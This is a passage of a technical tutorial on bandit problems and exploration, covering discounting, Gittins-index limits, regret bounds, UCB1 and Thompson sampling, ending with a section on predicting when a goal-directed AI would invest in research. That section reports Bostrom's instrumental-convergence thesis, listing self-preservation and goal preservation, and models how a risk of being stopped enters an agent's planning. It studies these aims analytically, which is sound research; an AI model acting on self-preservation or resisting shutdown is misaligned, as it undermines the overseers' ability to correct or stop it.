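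Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) is the classic source on the problem, and it showed that if the weight of a payoff depends only on how far away it is, constant-rate discounting is the only kind under which the agent always keeps to its plans. Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans exactly when the ratio between the weights of any two future dates stays the same as time passes.

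A fixed deadline satisfies that test, and so does an unknown risk of being stopped. Suppose the chance of being stopped in each period is either 0.5 or 0.01, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A payoff one period away then has weight 0.745. If the agent survives five periods, the low risk has become much more probable, and the next period has weight 0.974 relative to the current one. The agent seems more patient over time only because it has updated its beliefs, and it has no reason to change its plans. It still can't rely on the index theorem, because its discount rate isn't constant.

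A hyperbolic discounter can put off research forever. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) uses a simpler version of such preferences, in which the agent multiplies payoffs in the current period by a number b greater than 1 and discounts later ones at a constant rate. Suppose a method has a one-in-ten chance of paying 1 per period forever and otherwise pays nothing, the fallback pays 0.5 per period, and γ = 0.9. Compared with the fallback, a trial loses 0.4 on average now and gains a discounted 0.45 later. With b = 1.2, the immediate loss counts as 0.48, so the agent won't run the trial today. Running it tomorrow looks worthwhile because both the loss and the gain are in the future, which gives the plan a value of 0.9 × (0.45 − 0.4) = 0.045. But tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation and puts the trial off again.

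A naive agent always expects to run the trial tomorrow and never does. A sophisticated agent foresees the delay and would give up as much as 0.0375 in reward today to force itself to run the trial tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at different times as different players in a game, and show that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its preferences will change.

The worst case in Lattimore and Hutter's paper is an agent that looks only two periods ahead. It can collect 1/2 now, or 2/3 next period, or 3/4 the period after, and so on. It always plans to collect next period, so it never collects anything. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of horizon, although this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that small departures from consistent discounting cause only small losses, so rounding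 errors do little harm to an agent with a nearly constant γ.

### Switching costs

Switching between projects usually takes money or effort, such as retooling a laboratory or relearning a technique. Banks and Sundaram asked whether a modified index could account for this. They allowed the index to depend on whether the arm is already in use, since otherwise it could not reflect the advantage of staying with an arm to avoid switching.

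Their proof uses sure arms, which pay a fixed amount, and long shots, which turn out on first use to pay either 1 forever or 0 forever. Each move to an arm costs c. Their numerical example sets γ = 1/2 and c = 1/2.

1. A sure arm that pays a must have an index of a if the agent is using it and a − c(1−γ) if it is idle, because paying c once is equivalent to paying c(1−γ) in every period. Any valid index must put arms in the same order as these values.
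2. Let the agent be using a long shot with a 3/17 chance of success. Comparing it with an idle sure arm gives it an index of 0.300, the same as without switching costs.
3. Let a second long shot, with a 27/50 chance of success, be idle. Comparing it with a sure arm that the agent is using gives an index of 0.302. This takes account of the cost of trying the long shot and the cost of returning to the sure arm if it fails.
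4. Now offer the agent the two long shots together while it is using the first. The indices tell it to move to the second, which is worth 0.580 in total. But staying with the first, and moving only if it fails, is worth 0.592.

The second long shot's index was too high for this comparison because it included the value of being able to return to a sure arm after a failure. Returning to the first long shot isn't worthwhile, since that arm yields an average of 3/17, or about 0.18, per period, and the cost of returning is equivalent to 0.25 per period. An arm's value therefore depends on which arm the agent would return to, so it can't be calculated from one arm alone.

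A cost that the agent pays only once per arm does not stop the index rule from being optimal. Banks and Sundaram give the example of Weitzman's boxes, where opening a box costs money but going back to it later is free.

Since then, researchers have found optimal policies for problems with switching costs only in special cases, according to *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021), which itself uses approximation. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) gives an index-type rule for one class of problems that always earns at least half the best possible payoff, even when switching has a cost for closing down the old arm and another for setting up the new one. Without discounting, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a regret of order (T/log T)^(2/3) over T trials.

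An agent that ignores switching costs when it calculates its indices loses at most the discounted total of the switching costs it incurs. Before these costs are subtracted, the index rule earns the best payoff possible without them, and switching costs can only lower the best achievable payoff. If the agent expects to incur a switching cost of 0.2 about three times, a better rule could raise its payoff by at most about 0.6.

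### Arms that inform one another

An arm's index reflects what the agent learns about that arm by pulling it, but not what the agent learns about other arms. The ten-period project described earlier has a 0.2 chance of producing a method that pays 5 per period, while the fallback pays 1. At γ = 0.9 the project's index is 0.48, which is below the fallback's 1, so the agent shouldn't start it. Suppose a one-period pilot study, which pays nothing itself, would show whether the project will succeed. The pilot's index is 0, so an agent following the index rule skips it too, uses the fallback forever and earns a discounted total of 10.

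The agent would do better to run the pilot. The agent gives up 1 in the first period, but with probability 0.2 it then learns that the project will succeed, which makes the project worth 17.43, compared with 10 for the fallback. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × 7.43 = 1.34, so running the pilot is worth 0.34 more than using the fallback forever.

An easy remedy here is to treat the pilot and the project as two stages of one arm. The index of the combined arm is 1.12, and the agent correctly starts it. This works because the pilot gives information about only one project. If the pilot gave information about several rival projects, the combined arm would include a choice between them, and the index theorem doesn't cover arms that contain choices.

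Some dependent arms make the decision simpler. If one of two coins lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which, it should always toss the one more likely to be the 80 per cent coin. Kim, Cha and Lee (2002), in *A Note on the Two Dependent Bernoulli Arms*, describe this as a well-known result for any prior that allows only two possibilities, and say that it fails for priors in general. But it can fail even with two possibilities. If one arm either always pays 1 or, more probably, always pays 0, and the other always pays 0.5, a patient agent should try the first arm although its expected immediate payoff is lower.

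When many arms are related, the usual compromise is to recalculate every index after each result. Scully and Terenin describe this for Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the settings for training a machine-learning model. Each possible input is a box, and a result at one input changes the estimates for similar ones. The recalculated index includes what past results showed about other boxes but leaves out what the next result will show about them, so a rule based on it would still never select the pilot study.

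This omission matters less when every input also has a chance of being the best one. Xie and colleagues found that the recalculated index matched or beat most established methods. Scully and Terenin's tutorial reproduces their experiments on three benchmark problems. The index or a minor variant came first in two and was competitive in the third. Nobody has yet proved how far from optimal the rule can be.

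### Arms that change while unused

The theorem assumes that an arm stays frozen until the agent uses it again. Real alternatives often change in the meantime, and researchers call such problems restless bandits. Suppose an agent can either work a team or let it rest, and the team produces 3 if it rested in the previous period and 1 if it didn't. The tired team's ordinary index is 1 and resting is worth 0, so an agent following the index rule keeps the team working and averages about 1 per period, while alternating between work and rest would average 1.5.

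In the 1980s Peter Whittle proposed a replacement index for restless arms. If the agent receives a subsidy for each period it leaves an arm idle, the Whittle index is the subsidy at which it is indifferent between using the arm now and leaving it idle. At γ = 0.9 the index is 3 for the rested team and −0.8 for the tired team, which means the agent would pay up to 0.8 to rest the tired team for a period. If arms don't change while idle, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

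The definition makes sense only if an agent that leaves an arm idle at one subsidy would also leave it idle at any higher subsidy. Researchers call such an arm indexable, and Gast and colleagues' program tests for this property.

Even when arms are indexable, following the Whittle index can lead to the wrong choice, because the index measures how much an arm is worth but not how urgent it is. Suppose one job pays 4 and can be done at any time, while another pays 3 but is available only now. Each takes one period and pays at once. Their Whittle indices are 4 and 3, so the agent does the first job and loses the second, for a total of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing the expiring job first is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6.

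Scully and Terenin say that the Whittle index gives a good policy under certain conditions, and that newer policies based on similar ideas perform even better under more general conditions. Niño-Mora's index for deadlines belongs to the same family. An approaching deadline changes every arm, whether or not it is used, so he added the time left to each arm's state and treated the arms as restless. The review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) refers to similar indices for switching costs, arms that take time to set up, and arms that are not always available.

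### Several arms at once, and several ways to use one

Suppose an agent has two teams and γ = 0.9. Jobs A and B each take one period and yield a reward of 1 on completion, while job C takes two periods and yields 2. The indices are 0.9 for A and B and 0.85 for C. If the teams follow the indices, they do A and B first, then one team does C while the other is idle, for a total discounted reward of 3.26. Starting with A and C, then doing B when A is finished, gives 3.33, so the index rule loses about 2 per cent here. Scully and Terenin report several proofs that the rule is close to optimal for queues with several servers.

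Choices about how to use an arm cause more serious difficulties. In Weitzman's problem the agent must open a box before taking the prize. Suppose it may also take a closed box without looking inside. For a box that costs 1 to open and holds 14 with probability 1/2, the best action depends on the value v of the agent's best alternative:

- Taking the box unopened is worth 7 on average.
- Opening it is worth 6 + v/2, because the agent can take the alternative if the box is empty.
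- Leaving it is worth v.

The agent should take the box unopened if v is below 2, open it if v is between 2 and 12, and leave it if v is above 12. The best choice for this box depends on the other boxes, so an index based on one box is not enough. Research managers face the same choice when they can either test a method first or adopt it straight away.

Fu and colleagues showed that the optional-inspection problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The index rule is still optimal if every arm passes a test that Whittle devised, which an agent can apply to each arm separately. In every state, one way of using the arm must be best whatever the alternative is worth. Scully and Terenin describe a relaxed version for cases where the test fails. The agent fixes in advance how it will use each arm, which may make the arm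 less valuable. Suppose that, for every arm, multiplying all its payoffs and costs by 1.25 would make up for this whatever the alternative is worth, with the alternative's value unchanged. The index rule applied to the fixed arms then gets at least 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the best total.

New arms can also appear while the agent is working. The index rule remains optimal if they arrive at random at a constant rate, or if they result from using an existing arm, as when solving one problem creates three more. Researchers call the second case a branching bandit. But if the agent knows that a far better option will become available in three periods, that date acts as a deadline. The agent should then choose among X, Y and Z as it did before, and it can't use an index to do so.

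Evaluating options separately can greatly undervalue a first step that they share. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) study an attacker trying to break into a computer network. A success after time T is worth e^(−T). A safe route takes 2.5 units of time and is worth 0.082. Another route has a first step that takes one unit and opens up twenty quick attempts, each taking 0.1 units and succeeding 10 per cent of the time. If these are treated as twenty separate routes, each takes 1.1 units for a 10 per cent chance of success, and the safe route looks best. But the attacker takes the first step only once, and the best policy is worth 0.177, more than twice as much as the safe route.

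Tan and colleagues proved that an extended index gives the optimal policy in such networks if their parts are joined end to end or side by side and the chance of success at any step does not rise after a failed attempt. The result holds even when separate routes later rejoin, a case that earlier exact results for branching routes did not cover. The same structure appears in research when one instrument makes many experiments possible or when different approaches would yield the same intermediate result.

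Whether the rule applies also depends on the agent's objective, since Weitzman's rule assumes that only the best prize counts. In *A more general Pandora's rule?*, Olszewski and Weber (2015) consider a student who tries courses to choose a major but also benefits from every course taken. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a rule of this kind is optimal for all costs and prizes only if the agent's payoff is the sum of an amount for each opened box, which depends on that box's prize, and a bonus that depends on the best prize.

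For other objectives, the rule can still work in some cases. In one example, the prizes are identical but each additional one adds less value, like a second drug for the same disease. The agent should take projects in increasing order of c/p, the cost divided by the probability of success, and stop when the next project's c/p is higher than the value of one more success. If a first success is worth 10 and a second adds 3, a project with c/p = 4 is worth doing before the first success but not after it.

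An agent may also care about more than the average result. Scully and Terenin discuss a queue manager who wants to avoid very long waits. With γ below 1, a job becomes less urgent after a long wait, so recent work sets γ above 1 and minimizes the expected value of γ^L, where L is the total time a job spends waiting and being served. Under certain assumptions about job lengths, and with γ chosen carefully, the resulting index rule makes extremely long waits as rare as possible.

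### A wrong prior

By the theorem, the index rule is best on average under the agent's own prior. If the prior is wrong, the index is wrong too, and how much the agent loses depends on whether the prior was too optimistic or too pessimistic. For example, with a fallback of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the one-trial method is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1/11.

- An agent that believes the chance is 0.05 when it is really 0.3 never tries the method. It loses 1.15 on average, or 23 per cent of the fallback's total of 5.
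- An agent that believes the chance is 0.3 when it is really 0.05 tries the method once, loses 0.23 on average and has then learned the truth.

Patience partly protects an agent from excessive pessimism. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1/101, so even the first agent tries the method. But an agent that puts the chance of success below 1/101 still won't try it, and if the real chance is 0.3, it forgoes an expected gain equal to 29 per cent of the fallback's total.

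A prior can have the right average and still be too confident. With γ = 0.9 and a fallback of 0.55, an agent that starts from Beta(10, 10) never tosses an untried coin, because it calculates an index of 0.537, which is below the fallback. With a uniform prior, the index would be 0.703.

The agent can check for this by repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors. Often it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If estimates of the chance of success run from 0.15 to 0.4, the method is worth trying at γ = 0.9 whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.05 to 0.3, the agent needs better evidence, such as the success rate of similar past projects, or a rule for acting under uncertainty about the prior.

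A cautious agent could assume the worst prior in the range, but for the range from 0.05 to 0.3 it would then never try the method, which is the worse of the two errors. Repeated worst-case reasoning can also make an agent contradict its earlier plans once it starts to learn. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019) address this problem in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, using a measure of value that allows for doubt about the probabilities and a relaxed definition of an optimal policy. They show that, for independent arms, the agent can still calculate a separate index for each arm and choose by comparing them. The resulting rule is optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others, and it compares well with existing bandit methods. An agent that can't defend even a range of priors can use methods from the regret tradition that need no prior.

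## Using regret when there is no discount factor

An agent without a defensible prior can't calculate a Gittins index, and an agent that counts every period equally has no γ to put into one. Both can still judge a way of choosing by its regret, the payoff lost compared with always having used the best arm. Suppose there are K arms, arm a pays μ_a on average, and the best arm pays μ*. In the notation of Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, the regret over T periods is

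Tμ* − E[total payoff] = Σ Δ_a × E[N_a],

where Δ_a = μ* − μ_a is arm a's gap and N_a is the number of times the agent uses it. If one drug cures 60 per cent of patients and another 50 per cent, and a doctor gives the second to 1,000 people, the regret is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 cures.

Expected regret averages over the luck of individual trials but not over how good the arms might be. A regret guarantee holds however good each arm is, whereas the index rule is best only on average under a prior. Regret is therefore the right measure for a long run of equally important periods when there is no agreed prior, such as when a website must choose between two layouts for its next million visitors.

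### The least an agent must explore

Robbins's 1952 rule brings the average regret per period down to zero in the limit. The smallest possible regret remained unknown, Ren and Zhang (2024) write in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, until Lai and Robbins found it in 1985. They considered only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms are like. This excludes rules such as "always use arm 2", which has no regret if arm 2 happens to be best and a great deal otherwise. Under any rule that qualifies, the agent must use each inferior arm at least about

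ln T / kl(μ_a, μ*)

times when T is large. For arms that either succeed or fail, the denominator is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from an arm with success rate p rule out the rate q. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The minimum regret is the sum of each arm's minimum number of uses multiplied by its gap.

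If two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, then kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. Since 1/0.0204 is 49, the agent must use the worse arm about 49 ln T times in T periods, which is 677 times in a million periods. Each use loses 0.1 of a success on average, so the total loss is about 68 successes.

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an arm that is really the better one. Suppose the agent has tried an arm n times and it has succeeded half the time. An arm with a true success rate just above 0.6 would produce such results with a probability of roughly e^(−0.0204n). Abandoning such an arm would cause a loss that grows in proportion to T, so the agent must keep the chance of this mistake to about 1/T. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes 677 trials.

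Regret is larger when the arms' success rates are closer together. If the rates are 0.50 and 0.51, the agent needs about 69,000 trials of the worse arm in a million periods. Each trial loses 0.01 successes on average, so the total regret is about 690 successes. Making the gap ten times smaller multiplies the number of trials by a hundred and the regret by ten.

The formula describes only long runs. In the first 275 periods, 49 ln T is more than T, so the agent couldn't make that many trials. Garivier and colleagues proved that regret grows almost in proportion to time at first, while the agent is using all the arms about equally, and becomes logarithmic only once it knows the arms well. They warn that with many arms the agent may never reach this last phase in practice. In their simulation of six arms with success rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent, actual regret stayed far below the Lai–Robbins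 formula. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

### Choosing by upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also gave rules that reach their bound in the limit, but these are hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a much simpler one, called UCB1, for payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. Use each arm once.
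2. For each arm, calculate its average payoff so far plus √(2 ln t / s), where t is the number of periods so far and s is the number of times the agent has used that arm.
3. Use the arm with the highest total, update its average, and go back to step 2.

The total is an upper confidence bound. After any given number of trials, the chance that the arm's true average exceeds this bound is at most 1/t⁴. The added term shrinks each time the agent uses the arm and grows slowly while the agent uses other arms, so the agent eventually tries every arm again.

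Suppose that after 100 periods the agent has used arm A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and arm B 20 times, with an average of 0.5. The totals are 0.94 for A and 1.18 for B, so the agent uses B. If B's average stays at 0.5, the agent will use it 29 times in a row before returning to A.

Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 is at most 8 ln T/Δ_a for each inferior arm, plus a small constant, after any number of periods, not only in the limit. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and a million periods, this bound is about 1,106 lost successes, 16 times the Lai–Robbins minimum. A more complicated version, UCB2, uses arms in blocks that get longer over time. It can bring the leading term in the number of times the worse arm is used as close as one likes to 50 ln T, almost the minimum of 49 ln T, but the constant then becomes very large.

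A common alternative is to use the arm with the best average most of the time and a random arm in a fixed share of periods. If that share is 10 per cent and there are two arms, the agent uses the worse one at least 5 per cent of the time forever. If their success rates differ by 0.1, that loses at least 5,000 successes on average in a million periods. Letting the share fall in proportion to 1/t makes the regret logarithmic, but the agent has to know a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next to set the rate safely. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, this method almost always did best when they tuned it well, and got worse quickly when they didn't. A variant of UCB1 that also estimates each arm's variance did about as well in most cases without such tuning, though they could not prove a guarantee for it.

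### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 paper on dividing patients between treatments contained another method, now called Thompson sampling. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, give it in this form for arms that succeed or fail:

1. Start every arm with the beliefs Beta(1, 1).
2. Draw one random success rate for each arm from the agent's current beliefs about it.
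3. Use the arm with the highest draw.
4. Add the result to that arm's record of successes and failures, and go back to step 2.

The agent thus uses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If the first arm has had one success and the second arm has had one failure, the agent uses the second with probability 1/6. An agent following the Gittins index with γ = 0.9 would use the first with probability 1, since its index is 0.80 and the second arm's is 0.50.

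For nearly eighty years, nobody knew whether Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that it matches the Lai–Robbins rate for arms that succeed or fail, and Agrawal and Goyal proved the same in a different way. The method starts from a uniform prior, but the guarantee holds for any fixed success rates, whether or not the prior is right.

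Agrawal and Goyal also cite experiments in which Thompson sampling worked better than other methods when results arrived late. They suggest that the randomness helps. An agent that follows UCB1 would repeat the same choice until new results arrived, while one that draws at random keeps spreading its trials across the options.

### The worst case for a run of known length

The Lai–Robbins bound is useless if the agent doesn't know how small the gap might be, because 1/Δ has no upper limit. But when the gap is tiny, choosing the worse arm loses little over a limited time. The table compares two figures for a million periods and two arms, where the worse arm succeeds half the time.

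| Gap | Regret from choosing at random | Lai–Robbins formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 690 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 6,900 |

In the last row, the formula gives more regret than an agent would incur by ignoring all its results, so a million periods is too short for the formula to apply. The hardest gap is just too small to detect in the time available. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) puts this gap at about √(K/T). Detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² trials of each arm, which for ε = √(K/T) is T/K trials per arm, or all T periods across the K arms. The agent therefore loses about √(K/T) per period for much of the run, a total of order √(KT).

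For every rule and every T, some set of K arms makes the regret at least a twentieth of √(KT) or of T, whichever is smaller. UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep regret to order √(KT ln T) in the worst case, and a later variant called MOSS removes the logarithm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the upper-confidence-bound method as essentially optimal in the worst case too.

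In the logarithmic bound, the arms are fixed and T grows, so the agent eventually has time to tell them apart, whereas in the worst-case bound, T is fixed first and the arms are then the hardest ones for that T. If an agent has logarithmic regret, its regret cannot keep growing like √T on any one set of arms, because a gap that is undetectable in a thousand periods can be easy to detect in a billion. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the two lower bounds together essentially settle the basic problem.

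The worst-case bound is more useful for planning because it doesn't depend on the unknown gaps between the arms' mean rewards. With K arms and T periods, the loss per period is of order √(K/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten arms, that is about 0.1 over a thousand periods and 0.01 over a hundred thousand.

### Agents that stop exploring and agents that never do

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, an agent that meets the Lai–Robbins bound uses the worse arm about 677 times in the first million periods and only about 113 times in the next nine million. It explores less and less often but never stops, because an arm it gave up for good might be the best one, and its regret would then grow without limit.

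An agent that is optimal under a fixed γ does give up for good, which is the incomplete learning described earlier. Take again the agent with γ = 0.9, a fallback of 0.65 and an untried coin, and suppose the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. With probability 0.2 the first toss is tails, and the agent leaves and loses 0.15 in every later period. Over a million periods, this adds 0.2 × 0.15 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 to the expected regret. Under the agent's own discounting, the expected loss is only 0.2 × 0.15 × 9 = 0.27, out of the total of 8 expected from always tossing the coin. *Optimistic Gittins Indices* (Gutin and Farias, 2016) states the general result that, for any fixed γ, there is a problem with two arms in which the regret of the index rule grows in proportion to T.

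A low-regret procedure can be just as unsuitable for an impatient agent. At γ = 0.9, the first 50 periods carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, an agent following UCB1 would typically choose the worse arm in about 20 of those 50 periods, since it has hardly begun to tell the two apart.

So a regret bound describes what a procedure achieves if someone follows it, and does not predict what an agent wants to do. At γ = 0.75, an agent with the same fallback never tosses the coin. If the coin is good, the agent's regret grows forever, but the agent has no reason to change because nearly all of that regret falls in periods it hardly values. A program that runs UCB1 also needs no desire for knowledge, since it explores only because its formula contains the term √(2 ln t / s). Predicting whether an agent would choose to explore requires knowing its discount factor,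 its beliefs and its fallback. The guarantees also assume that a bad trial loses at most one period's payoff, so they fail where harm is irreversible.

The two traditions also treat priors differently, and the regret tradition has the stronger case. A bad prior can stop a bandit agent from collecting the evidence that would correct the prior. Lattimore (2015) points out in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that a prior that makes regret unusually low for one arm must make it significantly higher for the others.

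### Index rules with low regret

Russo's 2019 theorem connects the two traditions by showing that a very patient agent's index is close to an upper confidence bound. Lattimore studied the index for a fixed number of periods, which Niño-Mora had proposed as an approximation. He proved that, with normally distributed payoffs and a flat prior, an agent following this index has regret of the same order as UCB1, both for fixed arms and in the worst case.

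As with the jobs that had a deadline, the index rule isn't always optimal. Lattimore gives an example with two periods left and payoffs whose noise has variance 1. The agent's beliefs about the first arm have mean 0 and variance 1, and its beliefs about the second have variance 1/2. An agent following the index starts with the second arm if that arm's mean is above 0.082, but the best plan does so only if the mean is above 0.116. If the mean is 0.1, the agent expects a total payoff of 0.318 from the index rule and 0.335 from the best plan, so following the index loses about 5 per cent.

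In simulations, the index rule was never much worse than the best methods from the regret tradition and often much better. Knowing the end date helps because the exploration premium falls to zero as the end approaches, whereas an agent using UCB1 still adds a bonus for uncertainty in the last period, when it can no longer use what it learns. Lattimore doubts that geometric discounting, which amounts to a constant chance of stopping, would give a similar guarantee for runs of every length.

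Gutin and Farias dealt with an unknown end date by raising the discount factor over time. They set γ = 1 − 1/t in period t, so the effective horizon equals the time elapsed so far. They also replaced the exact index with the quick-to-compute upper bound that Edwards used to start the search for a coin's index.

To see how this prevents incomplete learning, suppose the fallback pays 0.65 and, unknown to the agent, the untried coin always lands tails. The agent first tosses the coin in period 4, when γ has risen to 0.75. After tails it returns to the fallback, as it would with a fixed γ. But the coin's index keeps rising with γ and passes 0.65 again in period 24, so the agent tosses it again. It does the same in periods 108 and 430, with each wait about four times as long as the last.

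For arms that succeed or fail and uniform priors, Gutin and Farias proved that their rule meets the Lai–Robbins bound, including the constant. In their experiments it also had lower regret than Thompson sampling and other leading methods. The rule raises γ over time to keep regret low, so an agent that discounts at 0.9 would earn less discounted reward on average by adopting it.

*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling with the correct prior makes, on average, at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, where a mistake is a period in which the agent uses any arm but the best one. As with the index theorem, the arms must be independent and change only when used. The result holds for a fixed number of undiscounted periods, for geometric discounting, and for any other weights that never rise over time. An early version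 of the language model GPT-5.6 found the proof.

For a single period, the factor of two is easy to check. If the arm most likely to be best has probability q of being best, choosing it is a mistake with probability 1 − q. Thompson sampling chooses a wrong arm with probability at most 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q), which is less than twice 1 − q. The hard part of the proof is showing that what the agent learns doesn't make the ratio worse.

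### Settling for a good enough arm

Counting every pull of a suboptimal arm as a mistake treats the second-best arm as no better than the worst. That is the wrong standard when there are many arms and little time, and a procedure that has to find the best arm is also unsuitable. UCB1, for example, starts by trying every arm once, so an agent with a thousand candidate methods and a hundred periods would not finish the first step.

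*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates the problem with a very large number of arms. Each arm has a fixed reward, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, which the agent learns on first use. With K arms, the chance that the agent has found the best one after t periods is at most t/K. Yet an agent using Thompson sampling keeps looking, because some untried arm is almost certainly better than any it has tried. In the limit of infinitely many arms, it never uses the same arm twice, and its average reward per period is 1/2.

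The remedy is to keep playing the first arm within ε of the maximum, which takes 1/ε periods to find on average, however many arms there are. Russo and Van Roy measure the benefit by discounted regret, which weights a loss t periods from now by γ^t. Thompson sampling has a discounted regret of 1/(2(1−γ)), while this rule has at most 1/√(1−γ) with a suitable ε. At γ = 0.99 these are 50 and 10, and at γ = 0.9999 they are 5,000 and 100.

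The Gittins index gives the best ε for this example. One use reveals everything about an arm, so the index of an untried arm is √H/(1+√H), where H is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the index is 0.909, so the agent should keep the first arm that yields more than this, and its discounted regret is then 9.1. A more patient agent should hold out for a better arm, so the tolerance ε falls from 0.24 for a horizon of 10 periods to 0.09 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000.

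This example also shows that the guarantee about mistakes can be weak. With enough arms, every policy makes a mistake in almost every period, so Thompson sampling stays within a factor of two of the fewest possible mistakes even though it loses five times as much payoff as necessary.

When the payoffs are noisy, the agent can't be sure which arms are good enough. Russo and Van Roy's method, satisficing Thompson sampling, works as follows:

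1. For each arm the agent has already used, draw a random average payoff from its current beliefs.
2. Find the arm it used earliest among those whose draw is within a chosen tolerance D of the best possible payoff.
3. Use that arm. If there is none, try a new one.

With D = 0 this is ordinary Thompson sampling. Raising D makes the agent more willing to stay with what it has.

Russo and Van Roy's general bound on discounted regret has two parts. The first is the permanent loss from settling for an arm up to D worse than the best, which is at most D/(1−γ). The second is the regret built up while finding such an arm, which depends on how much information is needed to identify one and how much payoff the agent gives up for each unit of information. Raising D increases the first part and reduces the second. If a share δ of all arms is good enough, the second part is of order √(1/(δ(1−γ))), ignoring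 logarithmic factors. They proved that no method can improve on this order in the hardest cases, but their simulations suggest that the actual regret is lower when arm qualities are uniformly distributed.

The index rule is the better choice when the arms are independent, but often they aren't. In Russo and Van Roy's example of a website choosing among advertisements, each advertisement's revenue depends partly on features it shares with others, such as bright colours, and partly on something unique to it. In their simulation of 400 advertisements over 50 periods, ordinary Thompson sampling, which learned about the shared features but kept looking for the best advertisement, earned 0.67 per period. A satisficing version that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, and one that used them earned 1.21.

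## Predicting when a goal-directed AI would invest in research

An outsider may not know an agent's discount factor, beliefs or fallback. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that one can still often predict what the agent would do, because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Intelligent agents with very different goals are therefore likely to share these aims, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, acquiring resources and improving technology. Better technology, at its simplest, means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.

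Bostrom added exceptions. A technology's benefits have to outweigh the time and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with other systems. Even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it, or if the benefits didn't justify the investment, for example because it had a very high discount rate. It might also avoid a line of research because its final goal rules it out, because it has made a binding promise, or because the results could threaten its own stability.

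In the standard model, the value of information is the expected payoff of the best decisions with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decisions without it. This value is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the information would change no decision. It doesn't include what the agent gives up to get the information. In the earlier ten-period project, with a fallback of 1 per period and a 0.2 chance of a method that pays 5, learning for free whether the project would succeed is worth 1.49 at γ = 0.9. Finding out by doing the project loses 3.72 on average compared with taking the fallback. Bostrom similarly notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, and that the standard model leaves out agents that value knowledge for its own sake.

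### Six questions about the agent and the project

Bostrom did not say how high a discount rate must be to discourage research, and the threshold depends on the project. By the earlier rule, k periods of work are worthwhile if γ^k × (1 + g) is more than 1, where g is the expected improvement as a fraction of the fallback. The ten-period project, with g = 0.8, requires γ above 0.943. Answers to the questions below give the numbers for the formula or show that it doesn't apply.

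1. How does the goal weigh time? It may discount at a constant rate, have a deadline, or treat all periods alike. Some goals leave no room for research at all. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and any research would delay the milk.
2. How likely is the agent to be stopped? A constant risk h per period turns γ into γ(1−h), but only if stopping ends what the agent values. An agent that wants a disease cured may care just as much about cures that come after someone switches it off.
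3. How good is the fallback? If it paid 2.5 instead of 1, the ten-period project would require γ above 0.982. If it paid 5, no degree of patience would be enough.
4. How likely is a much better method, in the agent's own estimate? At γ = 0.99 the project is worth starting if its chance of success is above 2.6 per cent. At γ = 0.9 the chance has to be above 47 per cent.
5. Do the findings transfer? If half of all successes turned out to be useless in practice, the project would require γ above 0.967. If three copies of an agent shared a goal and could all use the method, while only one had to develop it, the project would be worthwhile even at γ = 0.9.
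6. Can a trial do lasting harm? With γ = 0.99 and a fallback of 0.5, a method that pays either 1 forever or nothing is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1/101. If a failure also destroys the fallback, the chance must be above 1/2, and more patience does not lower that figure.

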